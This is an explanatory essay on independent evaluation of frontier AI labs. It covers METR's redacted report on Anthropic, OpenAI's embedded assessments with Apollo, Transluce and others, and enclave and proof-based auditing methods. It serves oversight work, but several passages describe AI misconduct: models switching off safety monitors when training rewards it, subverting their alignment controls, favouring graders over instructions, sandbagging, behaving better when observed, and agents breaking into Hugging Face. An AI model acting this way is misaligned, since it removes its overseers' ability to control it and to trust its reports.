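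On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, also wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked to see the evidence. White (2026) replied for Anthropic a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and refused to give the committee either the full report or the missing information. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions made the work hard for others to verify, and regarded this as a trade-off that it continued to assess.

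White's reason, that the information could accelerate other developers, is mainly an argument against publishing it. A few members of the committee could read the report in a secure room without passing anything to a competitor, but she did not offer this. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions because he thinks there would be no assessment without them, but he wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

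In the same letter, White mentioned that Amodei had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Enforcing such a limit would require a much better measurement than METR could make. If the law allowed a company to progress at up to twice its old rate, an estimate of 1.9 with a plausible range from 1.1 to 2.9 could not show whether Anthropic was obeying the law.

### Evaluators who share an office

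Edwards calls embedded evaluation "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators may gradually take on the attitudes of the people they evaluate. Chiodo describes how evaluators could get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends.

Although contact with a company's staff may compromise an evaluation, Chiodo thinks evaluators need access to people more than to data, because an auditor with a million documents and no one to explain them can do no more than an auditor with nothing. METR's work supports him on this point, since METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the internal measurements meant.

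The assessment offers some evidence about the pressures on evaluators. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Few people have the skills to evaluate frontier research, and the companies want to hire them too, so such cases will probably be common. METR also admitted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This pressure would affect even evaluators who had no friends at the company.

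Anthropic also had some influence over what METR examined. The two had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment. METR had not reached any conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding. Still, the decision did not meet the National Academies' expectation that an independent verifier choose what to examine. The check would also have helped confirm a slowdown of the kind Amodei wants.

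An evaluator's insider status could affect the models as well as the evaluator. In August, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. Krywko writes that the models tended to give AI company employees more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning, although the effects were small on average. An evaluator who tests a model from an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. METR avoided this problem by not using the unreleased models, but it analysed scores from tests that Anthropic's staff had presumably run.

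Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and that any role without a counterpart goes unaudited. Two and a half full-time evaluators are far too few to cover every role at a company of Anthropic's size.

### Who pays

Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data, but no money. METR can afford to work without payment from Anthropic because it has other funders. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, for work that includes tracking recursive self-improvement and assessing risks. METR is more financially independent than Huawei's evaluation centre was, since Huawei paid that centre's costs, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

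Anthropic announced a different arrangement, with the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is to lead the partnership, which will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, an amount few non-profit evaluators could match. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

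Accenture also sells services based on Anthropic's models. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Anthropic's rules bar evaluators from holding its shares or depending on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic financially, but a damaging report on Claude would make Accenture's Claude-based services harder to sell.

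## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The promise followed details of the Hugging Face break-in that had alarmed the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations, announced two months later, give them much less access than that, though more than its outside testers used to get.

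OpenAI's older terms strictly limited what testers could publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI reviewed and approved whatever its testers published, to protect confidential information and check the facts. The sample contract clauses in the same post treat both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract itself as confidential, so testers who signed such a contract could not freely tell readers what they had agreed not to disclose.

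Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, which someone could exploit before the company fixes it. It is harder to justify for a finding about how OpenAI trained a model last spring, because the company can no longer change that training.

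### What the four assessors examine

The first phase began on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names the four assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The phase focuses on alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and on safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs.

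| Assessor | Subject | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What a model's internals reveal during training | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
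| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents |

Goodfire differs from the other three assessors. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. Like the specialists who help a company design its own tests, Goodfire adds little independent assurance.

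METR has more freedom, but only within the training run that OpenAI chose. It may decide what to look for in that run and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can also query the run's checkpoints directly, whereas at Anthropic it worked from the company's test scores. The largest run is a sensible place to look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, but METR would not see a failure that arose in another run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on an assessment of the company's monitoring.

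Transluce will check OpenAI's tests rather than its models. Suppose OpenAI asks a model 1,000 questions, and an automatic grader marks 20 answers as deceptive. If Transluce reads the transcripts and finds 30 more that the grader missed, the true rate is 5 per cent instead of 2, which an outsider could not discover from the published score alone.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They may also run some of their own tests. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI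 refused, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

### Apollo's four claims as a specification

Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious of the four and the closest in form to what CERN did for GSI. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for one kind of misconduct, subversion, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. An example would be a model altering the training data for the next model so that it shares the first model's goals.

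Apollo wrote down four claims that it thinks any developer must be able to make before continuing, to give assessors something as definite to test as GSI's written requirements. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo test a version of these claims.

| Claim | What would refute it | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive for subversion | A training task on which subversion earns a higher score | How weak or rare an incentive still counts |
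| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A test in which the model subverts its controls | How strong the tests must be, and how artificial they may be |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | One attempt | What counts as an attempt |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Subversive reasoning that nobody could have recognised | By whom, with what tools, and how reliably |

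For example, suppose a task gives a model one point if its program finishes within an hour, but a safety monitor slows the program so much that it finishes in time only if the model switches the monitor off. Training on this task would strengthen the habit of switching monitors off, although nobody wanted that. An assessor with the transcripts and scores can find such a task by comparing the average score with the monitor off and with it on. A single clear case contradicts the claim about training, just as a counterexample from PLCverif contradicts a requirement.

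Apollo Research has some reason to expect such cases. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader seems to reward over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders, according to Apollo's announcement of the pilot.

The claims are much less precise than a requirement for a PLC. The variable for the door's lock is either 1 or 0, so a program can decide whether the requirement holds in a given cycle. No such variable exists for subversion. If an agent deletes a log file because the disk is full, and the file also recorded the agent's own actions, one assessor may call it housekeeping and another an attempt to escape oversight. Apollo's assessors will have to argue for their classification of each case, because they can't leave it to a program as CERN's verifiers could.

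They also cannot search exhaustively. Somebody could in principle read every record of internal use, but a sample is more realistic. If Apollo read 3,000 sessions picked at random from a million and found no attempt, the rule of three would put the rate below one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence, which still allows for nearly a thousand attempts among the million sessions.

Monitors can cover more sessions than people can, but then the claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection. Suppose models had made ten attempts, each with the same independent chance of being caught. If the monitors catch half of all attempts, they would almost certainly have caught at least one, so a clean record is good evidence that there were none. If they catch only one in twenty, they would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time, so a clean record is weak evidence. Apollo therefore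 needs to know roughly how good the detection is before it can conclude anything from OpenAI's records of flagged behaviour.

The wording on detection has become weaker. In October, Apollo wanted developers to be able to say that subversive reasoning "would be detected". In the November pilot, the claim is that it would be "detectable". A model's written reasoning could be detectable, in that anyone who read it would notice the subversion, even if OpenAI's monitors missed it. The change may be unintentional, but it would matter in a specification. GSI's engineers had to correct nine requirements whose wording did not match what they wanted.

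Apollo's pilot has no client who, like GSI, can decide whether the behaviour or the wording of the requirement is at fault. If Apollo finds an apparent counterexample, OpenAI may reply that the behaviour was not subversion, which would amount to changing the requirement after the check. Apollo published its definition six weeks before the pilot was announced, so readers will at least be able to tell if anyone changes it.

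### One part of one model's training

What the claims can establish depends on how much Apollo sees. OpenAI says the first of two stages gives Apollo access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, and records of the changes OpenAI made to steer training. Apollo also gets computing power for its own experiments. But Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

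If Apollo finds a task that rewards subversion, even in the one part it can examine, it has refuted the claim about training. If it finds none, its conclusion covers only that part. A proof about one module of GSI's program was limited in the same way, but CERN could go on to the next module. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, told EconoTimes that the limits on what Apollo can examine may leave it without a definitive result. That seems right if Apollo finds no such task, but too pessimistic if it finds one.

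The pilot lasts four months, which is long by the standards of outside testing, but Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Apollo's two reports in four months would presumably be frequent enough for them. However, assessing models that OpenAI trains after the pilot will require a new agreement.

### What Apollo may publish

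One of Apollo's reports will cover training incentives, and the other will cover tests, internal use and detection. Each will describe Apollo's methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The rule about unfavourable findings protects an assessor's conclusions better than the evidence for them. Suppose Apollo concludes that training rewarded subversion on a family of programming tasks. OpenAI could not demand that Apollo drop the conclusion because it is embarrassing. But it could call the tasks, the scores and the number of cases confidential, and readers would then see the conclusion without its evidence, much as they did in parts of METR's report on Anthropic. Apollo may then say how the redactions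 affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Apollo Research calls this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and considers it an essential part of the agreement. The right improves on the 2025 contract clauses. It requires OpenAI to reveal little, because a sentence such as "we could not examine the later stages of training" discloses nothing about how the training works. It also discourages a company from refusing access without a good reason, because the assessor may publish the refusal.

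The terms for conversations are more unusual. Apollo may not publish something its staff learned by talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that one of the monitors did not run for a weekend in October. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitoring records. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and how this limits the conclusions.

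There is a case for this. Employees misremember, and an assessor may misunderstand a casual remark, so a company can fairly object to having such remarks published as facts. An attested statement is also worth more to a reader, because the company can be held to it. Much like a Siemens manual, it is the manufacturer's official description, which others can later compare with how the product behaves. But OpenAI attests for itself, so if an engineer's account differs from the official one and the records do not settle the matter, only the official one can reach the public.

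### Staff who talk to assessors

Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. An employee who fears management's reaction to a concern can therefore hardly use this route to raise it.

OpenAI's staff had reason for caution after it emerged at the start of October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) identifies them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that all three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face hack.

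On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied mishandling sensitive information, and wrote that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) describes them as accusing OpenAI of dismissing them for warning about the dangers of AI. OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed them after an investigation, that they had committed a "significant breach of trust", and that the dismissals were unrelated to their raising safety concerns.

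An outsider can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared and what permission they believed they had, but the dispute shows why permission needs to be clear. Employees on an approved list know that they may speak, but the list doesn't help colleagues who were left off it, and those are the people an assessor is likely to want to hear from.

### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September, after Altman's promise but before the agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter setting out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. These conditions are a convenient standard for judging OpenAI's terms.

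The signatories want evaluators to be independent, with full control over what they write, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on the findings. Transluce easily meets this condition because it accepts no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and desks. Goodfire's work fits the condition poorly if Mowshowitz is right about its nature. The signatories also want several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI has engaged four, but all of them are working on alignment and safeguards in the first phase, so none is examining biological risks.

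The letter's terms on openness, which allow only temporary redactions that protect critical interests, are harder to meet. In Transluce's agreement, OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could mean almost anything an evaluator sees, and Transluce mentions no date when redactions expire. Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested internally, and the public would learn nothing from Transluce about a model in that position until OpenAI released it.

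Transluce's full findings will nevertheless reach the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary. This comes close to the unfiltered communication with a company's board that the signatories asked for. It resembles the arrangement for Huawei, whose evaluators could always report fully to the government, except that the committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation and has no duty to any public authority.

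Evaluators should also be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, if they reach unflattering conclusions. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, so OpenAI has no funding to withdraw. But OpenAI can still decline to agree on the larger assessment planned for 2027, and Transluce lists no safeguard against that.

The letter's remaining condition is access similar to that of a highly privileged employee. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Anthropic came closer to meeting this condition when it gave METR access in August, but it came no closer to meeting the letter's condition on redaction, because it could remove any non-public information.

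### Altman's promise and OpenAI's answer

Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Engineers might mention there, for example, that they have muted half of a monitor's alerts, even though the written policy is that staff review every one. Assessors who see only the documents they requested would have no reason to ask about muted alerts.

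Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, replied on X that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for testing safety claims. This is a reasonable way to design an assessment, but it is also the minimum-information approach that the Frontier Model Forum prefers. An employee's access is valuable to an assessor partly because it isn't limited to what someone decided beforehand would matter.

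Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he sees them as a retreat from Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI did not mention that promise when it presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a claim he finds plausible. He hopes the pilot will be a step towards fulfilling Altman's promise.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Anthropic has also acknowledged the lack of standards. But Altman's phrase already implied one, because OpenAI knows what its own employees can see. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The assessors' reports should show how often it agrees, since both Apollo and Transluce have kept the right to describe the limits they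 worked under.

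## Examining a model without being given it

OpenAI limits what its assessors can learn mainly through contracts and lists of approved staff. Engineers are developing a technical alternative that gives a verifier what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access without handing over a copy of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes combining technical, physical and legal safeguards to provide such access to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

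The verifier also has secrets to protect, such as its test questions. If a developer sees these questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, and later scores will mean little. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly.

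### An audit inside a secure enclave

The operator of a data centre can normally read the memory of its machines. They can also run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read, defends against both.

Suppose a verifier suspects that a model is hiding its hacking skills. The verifier has 500 secret test questions and a probe that looks for signs of concealment in the activations. The developer has two terabytes of secret weights. An audit could follow these steps, which combine the procedure of Trask and colleagues with an earlier scheme from *TRUCE* (2024):

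1. The two sides agree on the software that will run, including the program that decides which results may leave. Each side reviews the other's code.
2. One side starts the enclave on a rented machine. The processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. The processor signs the hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. This signed report is the remote attestation.
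4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the agreed software. Each also checks that the report includes a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
5. The report contains a public key that the enclave has just generated. The developer uses it to encrypt the weights, and the verifier uses it to encrypt the questions and the probe. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
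6. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, the probe reads the activations, and the exit program releases 500 scores.
7. The enclave shuts down and the processor destroys the memory key.

Siemens's signature for FDBACK has four hexadecimal digits. The hashes in common use have 64, which makes deliberate forgery impractical. But a matching hash shows only that the agreed software is running. If that software contained a command to send the questions to the developer, the hash would still match. Both sides therefore need to read the source code and rebuild it into exactly the same program, a step that Huawei's evaluators in Banbury struggled with for years.

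Reading the code creates a new problem because the code that runs a frontier model is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code that call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The list would include matrix multiplication but not opening a network connection. The verifier then knows that the questions stay inside the enclave, whatever the hidden code calculates. CERN could reason similarly about a requirement that holds no matter what a hidden Siemens function returns.

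### Reaching the internals

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a full design for white-box audits of properties that black-box tests cannot reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities or hazardous knowledge that the developer has not fully removed. The design places the model in an enclave and adds a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which gives the verifier signals to analyse but never the raw weights. Controls on what leaves the enclave limit how much of the model anyone could extract from the results.

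A standard interface could greatly reduce negotiation, because the developer could approve a set of operations once and the verifier could then combine them without asking permission for each new program. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four operations in an architecture from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The verifier can read activations, alter them while the model runs, calculate gradients for the input, and see which of the model's specialised parts, called experts, process each token. Training the model is not on the list, although it was training that exposed the hidden abilities in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. An enclave could make training possible, because the retrained copy would never have to leave it.

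The conference paper includes a formal threat model, which sets out the attacks the design has to withstand, and an analysis of the remaining risks. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for production use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. The formal analysis can show that the design covers the attacks its designers considered, but not that a future program will follow the design.

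Pour Demain has measured how much such an audit slows a model. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave across eight GPUs and read the activations with a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. The figures come from McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform and has an interest in a good result.

| How the model runs | Time without enclave protection | Time with it | Slowdown |
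|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fast mode | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| One operation at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| One operation at a time, with the tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

The times in the table appear to come from another model. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that GLM-5.1 slowed by 7 per cent in the fast mode and 33 per cent with the tool.

In the fast mode, the graphics processor replays a recorded sequence of hundreds of operations for each token. The tool cannot read activations during a replay, so the main processor has to send every operation separately, and the enclave encrypts that traffic. Most of the slowdown comes from giving up the fast mode. An audit with both the tool and the enclave takes almost five times as long as ordinary use (2.168 ÷ 0.445), which is tolerable for a few thousand test questions. The trial tested the arrangement's speed but not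 its secrecy, because anyone can download GLM-5.1.

### How much may leave

The simplest control at the exit is a limit on the amount of data, which protects the model's weights much better than it protects ideas. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and only 10 megabytes may leave each day, removing them all would take nearly 550 years. But a one-page description of a new training method takes up about 3 kilobytes, or 0.03% of one day's allowance.

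The developer can keep training documents out of the enclave, since the tests do not need them. The architecture is harder to hide, because activations reveal how many layers a model has and how wide they are.

Ten megabytes a day is also too little for a verifier who wants to study activations outside the enclave. Llama 3.3, from which the two sandbagging models in the institute's game were built, has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, one token takes up 1.3 megabytes, so the daily limit would cover seven tokens. The verifier therefore has to do the analysis inside the enclave.

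The 500 probe scores, by contrast, need only about 2 kilobytes. The exit program could reduce them to 500 yes-or-no answers, which fit in 63 bytes and leave almost no room for stolen data. But the verifier then couldn't tell a score just below the threshold from one near zero, and might miss a pattern worth pursuing.

Ordinary answers can also leak value. Ten megabytes a day over 20 working days could hold about 33 million words, which a rival could use to train a model that imitates some of the original's skills.

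Anthropic already limits uploads from its systems to slow any theft of its weights, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. Such limits are difficult to apply to a public service, they write, because its servers may produce about a terabyte of tokens a day. At that rate, a thief who could disguise weights as answers might remove 2 terabytes in two days. They propose checking whether the model would plausibly have produced each token, given the random seed used to choose it. An audit produces far less text than a public service, so a strict upload limit is easier to impose.

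### What the pilots tested

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, has spent several years turning this idea into a working system. Its program PySyft collects each side's code and data and runs the computation once both sides approve it. OpenMined took part in every pilot below except Pour Demain's.

| Pilot | Model | Tests | What was really secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows from a public set of biology questions | Nothing |
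| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Tools for reading the internals | Nothing |
| AVERI, MLCommons and Google, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unused prompts from the AILuminate benchmark | Weights and prompts |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute and Google, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context | Weights and prompts |

The 2024 trial used a small model and five rows of data to try out the procedure. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* calls it the first practical test of NVIDIA's H100 enclaves for AI evaluation across two organisations. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), each side could approve or refuse every computation, and the evaluation ran in under two hours once the model and data were in place. Two hours would be a long time for an evaluation this small. OpenMined's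 *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed the main goal because neither side had a real secret to protect.

Google announced the next step in August 2026 with *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which reported that the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so readers learn that the procedure can work but not how Gemini performed.

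AVERI had black-box access, meaning it saw only the model's answers. Its one advantage over an ordinary test was that its prompts were secret. The conference paper proposes combining secret weights, secret tests and access to the internals, which none of the four pilots did.

Google's pilot also fell short of its own design. Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions that the engineers found too difficult to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or limit it to approved functions. AVERI knew this when it went ahead with the pilot. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's exact build because the build uses Google's private signing keys, although the source is open and outsiders validate the build process.

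A third weakness is that Google had several roles. Its service signed and verified the attestation, on a machine in its cloud. Trask and colleagues describe enclaves as secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude against the user. In this pilot, the cloud provider was also the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design is meant to require. Half of the paper's 30 authors work for Google, but they disclose all three weaknesses.

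The model ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 such processors, connected by encrypted links. Yet Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, and each new pair of organisations may have to repeat much of that work.

### Proving which model gave an answer

After a successful audit in an enclave, the verifier still needs to know that the public is using the same model. A developer could run its public service in enclaves too and let users check the attestation. Cryptography offers another way, which does not require trusting the chip.

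Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system for verifying which model produced an answer. A user today cannot tell whether an answer came from the advertised model or from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted. With FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach a proof to an answer, showing that those weights produce that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or repeating the whole calculation.

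A simpler check, which the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, shows how this is possible. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose a provider multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It claims that the result, C, has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 50. Once the provider has made its claim, the verifier picks random numbers, say *r* = (1, 2), and calculates:

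B × *r* = (17, 23)

A × (B × *r*) = (63, 143)

C × *r* = (63, 145)

The last two lines would agree if C were correct. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the standard method needs 125 billion multiplications, while this check needs 75 million. If the verifier draws each random number from about 2⁶⁴ possibilities and does the arithmetic in a number system of that size, a false claim has at most about one chance in 2⁶⁴ of passing. FlashProve and similar systems apply related random checks to every step of the model, using committed data that the verifier never sees.

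Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes FlashProve in detail and presents a competing system:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token following up to 1,024 others | A whole reply, with up to 16,384 tokens in all |
| Random choice of tokens | Not checked | Checked |
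| Secrecy of the weights | Protected | Lost after about 20,000 proofs |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |

FlashProve's secrecy makes it the better candidate for a closed model. However, its default proof establishes only that a particular token is the committed model's most likely continuation of a text. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply by a looser standard, but a reply that someone has cut short still passes.

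Proving takes a lot of computing time. On one H100, FlashProve handles batches of 24 texts of 1,024 tokens each at about 111 tokens per second, so each batch takes nearly four minutes. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same prompts on an ordinary installation, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar range of 70 to 95. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Each FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million texts if every batch is full.

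To reduce the work, an auditor could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. By the rule of three, a sample of 300 would probably catch a provider that used a different model for 1 per cent of its answers. The provider must not know the sample beforehand, or it could use the right model only for those answers.

A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve's proofs apply only to a version of Llama with 4-bit weights and whole-number arithmetic, not to the model in its usual form. It uses this version because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. In two sets of text, this version's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions, so long answers from the two models would usually diverge somewhere. Song objects that an honest provider serving the normal model may then be unable to produce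 a proof. Providers could serve the whole-number version instead, but an auditor would have to examine that version too.

Song's alternative is to check random samples of the computation the provider actually ran, allowing for small rounding differences. With the default settings, a provider that cheated on half of the computation would escape 105 independent checks with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But cheating on just under half of every answer would be within the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth would require 691 samples in each of three groups, or about 6.6 times as much checking. Song's main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds.

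Anthropic has had the logic of FlashProve's protocol checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but has only tested the software that implements it. CERN's work had a similar gap between what had been proved and what ran on the controller. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, calls FlashProve "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

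Even a perfect version would show which model was used, but not whether that model was safe. If a model with a backdoor gave a harmful answer, the proof that it had done so would be as valid as any other. An auditor could use the proof to confirm that the model that produced a particular answer was the same one that someone had examined. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help enforce limits on the pace of AI development. They could identify models that a company admits to using, but could not reveal one that it trained in secret.

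### Flawed hardware and trust in its makers

Two 2025 papers give reasons to qualify the conference paper's description of enclaves as ready for production. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, states that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certification. ANSSI still considers it a useful additional layer of defence because it makes attacks by the machine's operator harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current hardware resists determined attackers and suggests that secure evaluations may need new chips.

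Mistakes in the surrounding software can also undo the protection. WhatsApp uses enclaves so that an AI can summarise messages without Meta, WhatsApp's owner, being able to read them. The security company Trail of Bits examined the system before launch and found several vulnerabilities that compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta has fixed. Trail of Bits warns in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that every input the attestation does not measure can become a weakness (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave).

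Suppose the attestation covers an audit program but not the settings file that specifies where its error messages go. The machine's operator could enter its own address in that file and cause an error whenever the program read a test question. The error messages would then leak the questions to the operator, even though all the hashes matched.

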